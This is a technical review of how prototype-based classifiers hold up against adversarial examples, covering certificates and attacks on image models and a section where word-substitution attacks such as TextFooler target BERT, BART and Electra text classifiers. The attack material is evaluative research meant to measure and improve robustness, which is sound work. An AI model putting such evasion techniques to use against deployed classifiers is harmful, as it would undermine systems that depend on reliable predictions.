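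The result is very different if the attacker's limit applies to pixels. The accuracies for the LPIPS model are upper bounds from attacks, while those for the pixel-based GLVQ model are exact:

| Threat | LPIPS prototypes | GLVQ on pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.3% | 48.6% |
| ℓ2 36/255 (about 0.14) | 51% | 41.5% |
| ℓ2 0.25 | 29% | 37.9% |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 23% | 35.2% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0% | – |

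At perturbation sizes of ℓ2 0.25 and ℓ∞ 2/255, the model that classifies fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly is more robust than the one that classifies 80% correctly.

These results are consistent with the certificate, which guarantees that the model gives the same answer for the original and every image within a certain LPIPS distance of it. About half of the images the model classified correctly had such a guarantee, yet an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 fooled the model on all of them. The altered versions of the certified images must lie outside the guaranteed LPIPS distance, even though no pixel changed by more than eight brightness steps.

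To turn an LPIPS certificate into a pixel certificate, we need to know how far a pixel change can move φ(x). If φ has Lipschitz constant L, an LPIPS certificate of size c guarantees robustness to pixel changes smaller than c/L. AlexNet was not trained to keep L small, so tiny pixel changes can move φ(x) a long way. GMLVQ's learned map causes the same problem.

The attack also casts doubt on LPIPS as a measure of what people see. LPIPS matches human judgements better than pixel distance does on ordinary image changes, but under attack it assigned large distances to pairs of images that differ very little in their pixels.

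Laidlaw and colleagues found that training against LPIPS attacks also made their network more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Voráček and Hein did not see this effect and do not settle why. One difference is that Laidlaw and colleagues trained the whole network on attacked images, whereas Voráček and Hein trained only the prototypes and left AlexNet unchanged. Khan and colleagues train the embedding network to have a limited Lipschitz constant, so that a margin between prototypes also guarantees robustness in pixel space.

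## What interpretability constraints do to a shallow classifier

Prototype classifiers and neural networks differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of interpretability. A more direct test is to take one kind of model, restrict it so that people can interpret its decisions, and measure how its robustness changes. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*. They used shallow models, which compare MNIST images pixel by pixel without an embedding network.

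### Weighted similarities

The unrestricted model is a radial basis function (RBF) network. It stores a set of centres w_k, which are points like prototypes but don't belong to particular classes. For an input x, it computes the similarity to each centre and then a weighted sum for each class c:

$$s_k(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-w_k\|^2}{\sigma_k}\Big),\qquad \text{score}_c(x)=\sum_k a_{c,k}\,s_k(x).$$

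The similarity is 1 if the input coincides with the centre and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The temperature σ_k sets how quickly it falls. Every centre contributes to the score, whereas GLVQ uses only the closest prototype.

RBF networks have had a reputation for robustness since 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues called them "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, meaning that the networks had low confidence in their mistakes. Under FGSM with an ℓ∞ size of 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. A more conventional network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images with 97.6% confidence. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) turned this into a defence by rejecting low-confidence inputs. Robust accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, though, and by that measure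 a 55.4% error rate under a one-step attack is poor.

The weights make an RBF network hard to interpret. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to a centre that looks like a 4 and 0.2 to one that looks like a 9. If the weights are 1 for the first centre in class 4 and 10 for the second in class 9, the scores are 0.9 and 2.0, and the network classifies the image as a 9, so the most similar centre doesn't explain the classification. The scores also have no upper limit, so a score of 2.0 is hard to interpret on its own. Saralajew and colleagues find the same fault in several deep prototype models.

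### Evidence from absence

Classification-by-Components (CBC) restricts the weights so that each one is a share of the evidence for a class. It calls the centres "components", and a class can count either the presence or the absence of a component in its favour:

$$p_c(x)=\sum_k\Big[v^+_{c,k}\,s_k(x)+v^-_{c,k}\,\big(1-s_k(x)\big)\Big],\qquad \sum_k\big(v^+_{c,k}+v^-_{c,k}\big)=1.$$

All the weights are zero or positive, so the score is always between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only if every component that should be present matches perfectly and every component that should be absent has zero similarity to the input. Multiplying out the brackets gives a weighted sum of similarities plus a constant, so a CBC is still an RBF network, with restricted weights.

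Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 in *Classification-by-Components*. They gave one model only nine components for the ten digits. It recognized most digits by their resemblance to one component, but recognized a 1 mainly by its lack of resemblance to an 8.

Their version also allowed a component to be irrelevant to a class, and divided the class's score by the total weight of its relevant components. If a class had only one relevant component, with a weight of 0.001, a perfect match produced a score of 0.001/0.001 = 1, which is full confidence from almost no evidence. The 2024 version removes the division, and a component is irrelevant to a class if its weights for that class are close to zero.

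The old version also tended to get stuck during training. One such model had almost identical weights for the digits 4, 5, 8 and 9. A model that recognized the other six digits and guessed among these four would get about 70% accuracy, which is what models of that type achieved.

People can read some of the learned weights quite easily. In a CBC that compares small image patches, one set of weights for the digit 7 detects an upper right corner and the absence of two round shapes, and a second set detects the crossbar of a European 7. Saralajew and colleagues judged such examples by eye and acknowledge that the field still lacks quantitative measures of interpretability.

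Readable weights can also explain a failure without preventing it. In 2019, the Boundary attack changed a CBC's answer from 4 to 9 by brightening a few pixels near the top of the image. The weights showed that this worked because a top stroke counted against a 4 and in favour of a 9.

### The MNIST test

Saralajew and colleagues gave each RBF and CBC model 20 components, and GLVQ two prototypes per class. They trained every model five times and attacked it using AutoAttack with an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 1.0. "RBF-norm" is an RBF network whose weights for each class are positive and sum to 1, which makes it a CBC that can use only positive evidence. The tangent distance comes from GTLVQ, which replaces each point with a flat subspace. The last column follows from the first two.

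| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy | Correct answers retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 92.2% | 61.9% | – | 67% |
| CBC | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% | 78% |
| RBF-norm | 77.3% | 57.7% | 0.7% | 75% |
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% | 74% |
| CBC, tangent distance | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% | 88% |
| CBC, trained for robustness | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 72% |

These models are very small and probably not the best of their size, since GLVQ did better on clean images in 2019 with only one prototype per class. The constraints could hurt models with hundreds of components much more or much less, and the test covers only one dataset.

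### The cost of the constraints

RBF and RBF-norm make the cleanest comparison because both were trained the same way, with cross-entropy. Restricting the weights lowered clean accuracy by 15 points but accuracy under attack by only 4. CBC regained 10 points on each measure. Saralajew and colleagues credit its use of negative evidence, but some of the gain may come from its different loss, which rewards a gap between the score of the right class and that of the highest-scoring wrong class.

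Compared with the plain RBF network, CBC has 5 points less clean accuracy and 6 points more accuracy under attack. So the constraints cost accuracy here, but they didn't always cost robustness. The appendix gives results at two more perturbation sizes, and these change the picture:

| Model | Clean | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ2 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 92.2% | 82.0% | 61.9% | 29.9% |
| CBC | 87.4% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 52.2% |
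| GLVQ | 80.5% | 71.2% | 59.6% | 44.6% |
| RBF-norm | 77.3% | 68.3% | 57.7% | 43.4% |

The unrestricted network is the most accurate of the four classifiers at a perturbation size of 0.5 and the least accurate at 1.58. If accuracy falls linearly between the tested sizes, CBC overtakes it at about 0.66 and RBF-norm at about 1.1. Interpretability would therefore seem to reduce robustness if the classifiers were tested only at 0.5, and to increase it if they were tested only at 1.58.

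The advantage of RBF-norm at 1.58 is less certain than it appears in the table. Saralajew and colleagues trained four versions of each model, using either squared or plain distances and either one temperature per component or a single shared temperature. At 1.58, RBF-norm beat RBF in three versions and tied with it in the fourth.

The choice of distance mattered more than the constraints. Switching CBC to the tangent distance raised clean accuracy by 8.5 points and accuracy under attack by 16.4 points. CBC again had slightly lower clean accuracy and somewhat higher accuracy under attack than the unrestricted RBF network with the same distance, which had 97.8% clean accuracy and 80.0% under attack.

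### Why the certificates give another order

Five of the six models in the main table have certificates. Ranking these five by certified accuracy reverses the order of eight of the ten pairs compared with ranking by accuracy under attack, and nine compared with ranking by retained answers. CBC with the tangent distance has the highest accuracy under attack of the five and the lowest certified accuracy.

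The proof behind the certificates shows why they can be so small. Take the simplest case, with positive evidence only, plain distances and one temperature σ. Moving an image by r changes its distance to each component by at most r, so each similarity shrinks or grows by a factor of at most e^(r/σ). In the worst case, the score p_y of the right class shrinks by that factor while the score p_j of a wrong class grows by it. The answer therefore can't change as long as

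$$r<\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{p_y}{p_j}.$$

If each class uses a single component, this is the hypothesis margin that certifies GLVQ. With 20 components, the proof allows for an image that moves directly away from every component supporting the right class and directly towards every component supporting the wrong one, which is usually impossible.

The models in the main table use squared distances, which make the bound looser still. A step of size r changes a squared distance by more if the component is far away, so the proof treats every component as if it were as far away as the farthest one, at distance β. It also gives every component the lowest temperature, σ_min. The condition becomes

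$$3r^2+2\beta r<\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{2}\,\ln\frac{p_y}{p_j}.$$

Suppose β is 10. At the starting temperature of 58, certifying a perturbation of size 1 requires the right class to score 2.2 times as high as any other. If training lowers the temperature of just one component to 10, the required ratio rises to about 100.

With plain distances and one shared temperature, CBC's certified accuracy rose from 0.2% to 36.0%, but its accuracy under attack fell to 61.5%. This version beat the plain-distance GLVQ on clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, so GLVQ's large lead in certified accuracy in the main table is weak evidence of which kind of model is more robust.

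Some of the looseness in the tangent distance's certificate is avoidable. The proof uses a bound of 2r on how much a step of size r can change the distance to a flat subspace, but the distance can change by at most r, so the certificate is half as large as it could be. GTLVQ, whose certificate doesn't have this factor of two, had a certified accuracy of 63.7% and an accuracy under attack of 81.4%.

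CBC's true robust accuracy could be between 0.2% and 68.1%, and GLVQ's between 32.3% and 59.6%. Saralajew and colleagues trust the upper figures because AutoAttack nearly matched GLVQ's proven robust accuracy in Voráček and Hein's tests. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because those tests used ℓ∞ attacks and models that decide by the closest prototype. CBC's exponential similarities are nearly flat far from a component, which could weaken the gradients that three of AutoAttack's four attacks need.

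### Training for the certificate

The bound is a formula, so Saralajew and colleagues could train CBC to enlarge it directly, up to a size of 1.58. The table compares ordinary and robust training for the four versions of the model. Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, both at size 1.0.

| Version of CBC | Ordinary training | Training for the certificate |
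|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, separate temperatures | 87.4 / 68.1 / 0.2% | 87.8 / 62.8 / 15.2% |
| Squared distance, shared temperature | 86.6 / 66.6 / 5.5% | 87.2 / 60.6 / 16.3% |
| Plain distance, separate temperatures | 77.6 / 54.6 / 23.8% | 83.7 / 61.3 / 35.0% |
| Plain distance, shared temperature | 82.6 / 61.5 / 36.0% | 83.5 / 61.0 / 35.1% |

With squared distances, certified accuracy rose by 11 to 15 points while accuracy under attack fell by 5 or 6. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the fall to the squared bound being looser. Training on a loose bound partly optimizes the model to resist combinations of changes that no attacker could produce.

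The ordinary model in the third row is a weak baseline because some of its components diverged during training, which makes the row's apparent success on every measure less convincing. In the last row, where the bound is tightest and ordinary training went well, training for the certificate made almost no difference.

The result also depends on how the loss weights misclassified images. For the squared distance with a shared temperature, weighting them more heavily raised clean accuracy to 92.5% but lowered accuracy under attack to 54.2% and certified accuracy to 0.5%.

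Saralajew and colleagues also plotted robustness curves for the last version in the table, with similar results. Training for a larger certified size improved robustness across the range of attacks and lowered clean accuracy. Ordinary CBC did about as well under attack once it was trained for a score gap of about 0.3, and larger gaps helped little.

### Robustness without robust training

Saralajew and colleagues list as an open question why shallow models resist attacks this well without any training for robustness. They tested two explanations for CBC. One was that training turns a CBC into something like GLVQ, with each class relying on single components, but they found robust models whose weights hadn't taken that form. The other was that a larger gap between the scores means more robustness. They trained 1,000 models that all classified a simple dataset perfectly, but the models with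 a larger average gap were not always more robust.

The constraint on the weights may supply part of the answer. With squared distances, a similarity can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{e\,\sigma}}$$

per unit of ℓ2 distance, which is about 0.11 at a temperature of 58. The weights for each class sum to 1, so no class score can change faster than that, and the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 0.23 per unit. An attacker would then need a perturbation of at least 1.3 to close a gap of 0.3, the gap that CBC's training aims for. At a temperature of 10, a perturbation of 0.55 might be enough, so two models with the same gap can differ a lot in robustness.

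An RBF network has no such limit, because large weights can magnify a small change in similarity. That fits its steep fall from 61.9% at size 1.0 to 29.9% at 1.58, but doesn't explain the 61.9%.

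## Deep networks with a prototype layer in place of the usual final layer

Prototype models classify photographs more accurately when the prototype layer is placed on top of an embedding network. The hypothesis margin then only bounds how far the embedding can move without changing the prediction, whereas an attacker changes the pixels. Khan and colleagues tried to make the margin informative about pixel changes by training the network so that small changes in the image move the embedding only slightly.

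### From the embedding back to the pixels

A margin of 1 in the embedding space does not by itself guarantee that an image's classification is robust to pixel changes, because in an ordinary network an invisible change to the pixels might move the embedding that far.

The missing piece is a limit on stretching. Let φ be the embedding network and f the head that turns an embedding into a class. Suppose that φ stretches distances from the image x by at most a factor L,

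$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

and that f gives the same answer for every embedding within ε of φ(x). Khan and colleagues prove that the whole classifier then gives the same answer for every image within ε/L of x. If x′ is at most ε/L away from x, its embedding is at most L · ε/L = ε away from φ(x), and f gives the same answer there by assumption.

With a margin of 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.2 if L = 5 and 0.01 if L = 100. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 of the full range is an ℓ2 change of 0.22, which is larger than either radius.

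The guaranteed radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L, so a small L alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Multiplying all embeddings and prototypes by 0.01 reduces L from 5 to 0.05, but it also reduces the margin from 1 to 0.01, so the radius stays at 0.2. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the margin and L shrink together, but they report how much their networks stretch distances without reporting the margins, so readers can't calculate the ratio from their results.

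The theorem applies to any head whose robust radius in the embedding space is known, not just to a prototype layer. This includes an ordinary linear head, since the distance to a flat boundary is easy to compute.

### A penalty on stretching

To train a network that stretches little, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training image x to get a neighbour x′, and add a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

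$$\lambda\,\max\big\{0,\ \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|^2-L^2\|x-x'\|^2\big\}.$$

The penalty is zero if the network stays within the limit L for this pair of images. Computing it takes one extra pass through the network per batch, which is much less computation than attacking every image during training.

They chose L = 0.032 and a weight λ of 10. The trained networks still often exceeded the limit. The table shows how often they did so on the sampled pairs, the average factor by which they stretched the distance, and the clean accuracy at three weights. Imagenette is a set of ImageNet photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, shrunk here to 64 by 64 pixels.

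| Dataset | λ | Pairs that break the limit | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
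| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

On MNIST, the average stretch of 0.028 is below the limit of 0.032, but the theorem needs the limit to hold in the worst direction. Random noise almost never points that way, whereas an attacker who follows gradients looks for such directions. Suppose the MNIST network is roughly linear over the distance that the noise covers. Its embedding has 16 numbers, so at most 16 independent input directions can affect it. Noise spreads evenly over all 784 directions, so most of it doesn't change the embedding. The worst direction then has at least √(784/16) = 7 times the average stretch, or about 0.2, which is six times the limit. The same calculation for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values and 64 embedding numbers, gives at least 0.56, or 17 times the limit.

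Khan and colleagues state that ε/L is therefore not a certified radius and that all their robustness results are empirical. One could get a certificate by building the embedding from layers that cannot increase distances. The thesis *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks* develops such a layer, which relies on an explicit bound instead of sampled pairs. A prototype head on such a network would have a provable radius equal to its margin.

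An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, April 2026), reported that GLVQ with the penalty consistently beat GLVQ without it on all three datasets. It used L = 1 and tested only FGSM attacks. Khan and colleagues later found that the penalty has almost no effect once L is above about 0.7, because ordinary training already keeps the average stretch below that. They also report that in preliminary experiments with L = 1, the attack was mistakenly set up to increase the penalty along with the classification loss, which made the models look much more robust than they were. Those were probably the experiments published in April, so their results are weak evidence for the method.

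### Three heads on one embedding

The later experiments change only the head. Khan and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network with an ordinary linear head, then froze the network and fitted two other heads to its embeddings. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundaries as far as it can from the training examples. The other was GLVQ with one prototype per class. They did all this with and without the penalty, which gives six models per dataset, and tested each model on a held-out fifth of the training images.

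Each prototype is stored as an image so that people can look at it. It starts as a randomly chosen training image, and training adjusts its pixels by following gradients through the frozen network. Attackers make adversarial examples in the same way, so a prototype might still look like the photograph it started from even after its embedding has moved away from that photograph's embedding.

Each cell below gives the clean accuracy without the penalty, then with it:

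| Head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 / 98.4% | 79.0 / 76.3% | 73.2 / 65.2% |
| SVM | 98.3 / 98.5% | 78.8 / 76.8% | 78.1 / 68.4% |
| GLVQ | 97.8 / 98.1% | 79.2 / 76.5% | 76.4 / 67.2% |

Switching to prototypes never lowered accuracy by as much as 2 points. The penalty did not lower accuracy on MNIST, but it lowered it by 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 to 10 on Imagenette. Some of the drop on Imagenette may be due to unfinished training, because the penalized network learned more slowly and every network got the same 50 passes through the data.

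The headline result is from MNIST. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ size of 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy, while all three models without the penalty fell to almost zero. That comparison credits the penalty, since plain GLVQ collapsed along with the others. The Carlini-Wagner attack separates the two ingredients better. These are the mean ℓ2 changes it needed on MNIST:

| Head | Without penalty | With penalty |
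|---|---|---|
| Linear or SVM | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| GLVQ | 1.57 | 2.93 |

On MNIST, the penalty multiplies the required change by 1.9 to 2.0 with either head, and the prototype head multiplies it by 1.6 to 1.7 with or without the penalty. Both therefore improve robustness, almost independently, and the penalty helps slightly more. Khan and colleagues call the head the dominant factor, which fits the results on colour images better than these.

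On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not make GLVQ more robust to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which needed a mean change of 0.194 with or without it. Both GLVQ models needed clearly larger changes than the four models with linear or SVM heads, so the gain in robustness came with the GLVQ head. That gain is small in absolute terms, because 0.194 is less than the ℓ2 size of shifting every pixel value by one brightness step.

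The results on Imagenette are less clear. The penalty raised GLVQ's mean change from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within one standard deviation. Repeating the attack on the ordinary linear model moved its score from 0.36 to 0.46, almost four times as much, which put it above both GLVQ scores. Under PGD, the SVM head with the penalty did best over the range where accuracies were still substantial, and GLVQ with the penalty came second. Under FGSM, GLVQ with the penalty led from about 4/255 onwards. Khan and colleagues treat the FGSM results as their primary evidence on this dataset because those results varied least, but FGSM is also the weakest of the three attacks, so its results can be stable and still be wrong.

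The robustness curves cross here too. On the colour images, the penalty helped the linear and SVM heads at small perturbation sizes. The benefit faded at larger sizes, where plain GLVQ overtook them in several tests.

### How far to trust the attacks

All these accuracies are upper bounds, and probably loose ones. Khan and colleagues ran PGD from one random starting point per image, with 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets, and left AutoAttack for future work. On MNIST at 0.20, the best model's accuracy was 81% under FGSM and 53% under PGD, and a better attack could well lower it further.

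The attacks used cross-entropy loss against the linear and SVM heads but the GLVQ loss against the prototype head. Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss alone can change measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points, so part of the difference between heads under FGSM and PGD may come from the attacks' different losses rather than from the heads themselves.

The experiment also doesn't include an adversarially trained network, which makes the results look better than they are. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.3. Even the shallow GLVQ model built on ℓ∞ distance has a proven accuracy of 80.8% at that size. The experiment's 53% at a size of 0.2 is a large improvement on an undefended network of the same design but a poor score for a robust MNIST classifier.

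### The prototype head is a linear head

There is a deeper problem with crediting the prototypes. GLVQ with one prototype per class picks the class c whose prototype w_c is closest to the embedding z. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$-\|z-w_c\|^2 = 2\,w_c\cdot z-\|w_c\|^2-\|z\|^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it can't affect which class the network predicts. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant, which is exactly what a linear head computes. Copying the trained prototypes into a linear layer would therefore give the same answers, with the same robustness, from a network with no visible prototypes.

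The conversion also nearly always works in the other direction. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores for an image by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. With ten classes and an embedding of at least nine numbers, a suitable choice of vector turns almost any linear head into ten prototypes. These prototypes might not be the embeddings of real images, though, whereas Khan and colleagues require theirs to be.

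The three heads in the experiment therefore draw the same kind of boundary and differ only in where training puts it. If GLVQ is more robust, the reason must be its training loss or the restriction to embeddings of images, rather than comparing an input with examples. A large margin in the embedding space doesn't seem enough to explain the difference, since the SVM is designed to produce one and gained much less. Khan and colleagues say they expected the two heads to perform similarly, and they don't explain why they didn't.

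As an easy check, testers could also use the conversion to turn all three heads into linear layers and attack them with the same set of losses, which would remove the mismatch between the attacks. The equivalence doesn't hold with several prototypes per class, because a class's region can then have corners and dents that no linear head can produce. This experiment didn't include that case.

### Language models with a prototype layer

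Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, tested whether prototypes make text classifiers harder to fool. They replaced the final layer of three language models, BART, BERT and Electra, with one that measures the distance from a text's embedding to each of a set of learned prototypes. A further layer turns these distances into class scores. The prototypes start out random and without a class, and people interpret each one by reading the training texts closest to it. In both the prototype models and the ordinary ones, they kept all but the last layer of the language model fixed, because the prototype models did not train properly otherwise.

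The datasets were film reviews (IMDB, two classes), news articles (AG News, four) and Wikipedia articles (DBPedia, nine). Clean accuracy with and without prototypes differed by less than 1 point on all three.

Text has no natural counterpart to an ℓp limit. The five attacks instead make edits that are supposed to preserve the meaning. PWWS and TextFooler swap words for synonyms, BAE asks a language model for words that fit the context, DeepWordBug alters characters, and TextBugger does some of both. All were black-box attacks. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors, or one minus the share of correct answers retained. These averages over the five attacks and three language models follow from the published figures:

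| Dataset | Ordinary final layer | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average over settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 59% | 39% | 49% |
| DBPedia | 37% | 21% | 26% |
| IMDB | 82% | 54% | 68% |

With the best settings, prototypes lowered the attack's success rate in all 45 combinations of attack, dataset and language model. TextFooler, one of the attacks, fooled the ordinary BART model on every film review and the prototype version on 73%.

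But the "best" settings are those with the lowest attack success rate, picked from a grid of up to 270 combinations, and the ordinary models were not tuned this way. Averaged over the settings, the overall reduction shrinks from 22 points to 12. That average somewhat understates the benefit, since the grid includes settings that nobody would choose, such as two prototypes for nine classes. A user who tunes the model sensibly on separate data would probably see a reduction of between 12 and 22 points.

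A second test gives a much less favourable picture. Sourati and colleagues collected altered texts that had fooled three other language models and gave them to every classifier. Averaged over the same combinations, accuracy on these texts was:

| Model | Accuracy on the collected texts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary final layer | 75.7% |
| Prototypes, best settings | 79.6% |
| Prototypes, average over settings | 72.2% |
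| Ordinary final layer, trained on altered texts too | 82.7% |

The best prototype models gained 4 points, but the average ones lost more than 3. Averaged over settings, prototype layers beat the ordinary layer in only 31% of the combinations.

One possible reason for the difference is that the attacks in the first test search for an edit by querying the model and using its scores. If a prototype layer makes those scores less informative, the search fails more often even when a successful edit exists. This would be the text version of gradient masking. Collected texts don't depend on the model's scores, so the prototype layer would not have this advantage on them. A white-box attack would help test this explanation, but nobody ran one on these models.

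The last row of the table shows adversarial augmentation, which adds altered texts to the training data of an ordinary model. It beat even the best prototype models in 71% of the comparisons, but it needs those extra texts and probably benefited from training on the same types of attack used in the tests. With Electra on AG News, however, prototypes raised average accuracy from 66% to 78%, while augmentation left it almost unchanged at 65%.

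Two settings mattered for robustness. Models with only two prototypes did poorly, while those with 4 to 64 did about equally well. Robustness also fell when training pulled the texts tightly around the prototypes. This suggests a trade-off with interpretability, because Sourati and colleagues describe tight clusters as making the prototypes easier to interpret. Pulling the prototypes towards real training texts, which is also meant to aid interpretation, made no difference to robustness.

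The prototypes did help explain some failures. The DBPedia entry for Saint Eigrad was closest to prototypes for people and organizations. After an attack changed "saint" to "St" and then to "street", the closest prototypes were for places, and the model classified the entry as a place.

The head in this experiment does change the architecture, because several distances feed into each class score. The underlying language model is the same, but its last layer was trained together with each head, whereas the image networks were frozen. The difference of 12 to 22 points is therefore due to the prototype layer and the training that comes with it, and it applies only to attackers who query the model.

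### Prototypes added to adversarial training

The networks in the experiments so far had prototypes but no robust training. Adv-DPNP, a model from 2025, combines prototypes with adversarial training. It extends the model in *A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning* (2025), which gives each class a positive prototype that attracts its images and a negative one that repels them. In earlier work on MNIST, the learned negative prototypes resembled the positive prototypes of similar digits, so the model uses the prototype of the nearest other class as the negative one.

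In Adv-DPNP, a class's prototype is also its weight vector in the final layer, so the prototypes add no parameters. All prototypes are rescaled to the same length, so the class with the largest weighted sum is also the class with the closest prototype. The network trains on every image along with a version attacked with PGD. Both versions are used to update the embedding network, but the classification loss on the attacked images doesn't update the prototypes, so that attacks don't shift them. Another loss term, similar to the one in TRADES, penalizes differences between the outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image.

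Its developers trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, with this method and four others, all against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies, and AT-HE fixes the lengths of the embeddings and weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4 / 0.0% | 76.2 / 0.0% |
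| Adversarial training | 83.8 / 48.2% | 57.9 / 25.0% |
| TRADES | 81.4 / 49.0% | 58.0 / 25.1% |
| MART | 79.6 / 48.2% | 53.6 / 25.6% |
| AT-HE | 80.3 / 47.3% | 57.1 / 25.7% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.6 / 49.2% | 59.8 / 25.4% |

Adv-DPNP has the best clean accuracy of the five adversarially trained networks on both datasets, though still well below that of ordinary training. Its robust accuracy is 1.0 point above plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points above on CIFAR-100. It is also 0.2 points above TRADES on CIFAR-10, but below MART and AT-HE on CIFAR-100. With 10,000 test images, chance alone gives each CIFAR-10 score a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the robust accuracies are close to a tie.

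The prototypes can't account for all of even that 1-point gain. TRADES has no prototypes, but it uses a consistency term much like the one in Adv-DPNP, and it gained 0.8 points over adversarial training. The prototypes are more likely to have helped clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, TRADES lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy relative to adversarial training, while Adv-DPNP gained 0.9. Protecting the prototypes from attacked images may explain the difference, but the comparison changes too many things at once to be sure.

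These results also provide the adversarially trained baseline missing from Khan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Plain adversarial training left 63.7% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 size of 0.5. If that share of images can withstand perturbations of 0.5, the mean minimal perturbation is at least about 0.32, compared with 0.194 for GLVQ. PGD may have overstated the 63.7%, and a ResNet-18 is much larger than a three-layer network, but adversarial training appears to improve robustness far more here than changing the final layer.

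Adv-DPNP was also tested for gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 500 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 53.3% to 52.5%, and using 20 random starts instead of one lowered it by half a point. AutoAttack lowered it to 49.2%. These results suggest that the single random start in the GLVQ tests is a smaller concern than the lack of other kinds of attack.

The prototypes did reorganize the embedding space. One measure of class separation divides the distance between a class centre and its nearest rival by the average distance of the class's images from their own centre. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.61 for adversarial training and 1.62 for Adv-DPNP, although the comparison treats the other networks' weights as class centres, which they were never trained to be. Despite the much larger separation, robust accuracy was only about 1 point higher. This is consistent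 with the composition theorem, because a wider gap between classes doesn't help if the network stretches small changes by a similar factor. On clean images, the ordinarily trained network had the smallest spread within classes relative to the spread between them, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

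## Attacks on the explanations of part-prototype networks

The deep prototype models in the previous experiments turned a whole image or text into one embedding before comparing it with prototypes. Part-prototype networks compare separate regions of an image instead, so they can show which part of a photograph resembled which stored example. An attacker can therefore target the explanation as well as the predicted class, because a small change to the pixels may alter either or both.

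### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the model that most later part-prototype networks build on. Their main test used CUB-200-2011, or CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. Each vector is the embedding of roughly one region.
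2. The prototype layer measures the distance from each of the 49 embeddings to each prototype and converts it into a similarity. There are ten prototypes per species.
3. For each prototype, the layer keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. The final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up into a score for each species.

In symbols, with z_k for the embedding of region k, p_j for a prototype, a for the weights and η for a tiny constant that keeps the similarity finite,

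$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\eta},\qquad \text{score}_c=\sum_j a_{c,j}\,\max_k\, s(z_k,p_j).$$

For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype matched the head with a similarity of 6.5 and another matched the wing with 4.4.

Training pulls the embedding of at least one region of each image towards a prototype of the image's species and pushes the embeddings of the image's regions away from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the closest region embedding from a training photograph of the same species. Each prototype therefore comes from a real image region, which the network can display next to the matching region of a new photograph.

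Chen and colleagues argue that this resembles how ornithologists or doctors explain a difficult identification, by pointing to telling parts and comparing them with known cases. They also stress that the network uses these comparisons to classify the image. Post-hoc methods explain a network after it has been trained, so their explanations may not match what the network computed.

ProtoPNet's design had little effect on clean accuracy. Across six embedding networks, its accuracy on cropped CUB photographs ranged from 3.5 points below the ordinary network's to 2.9 points above it.

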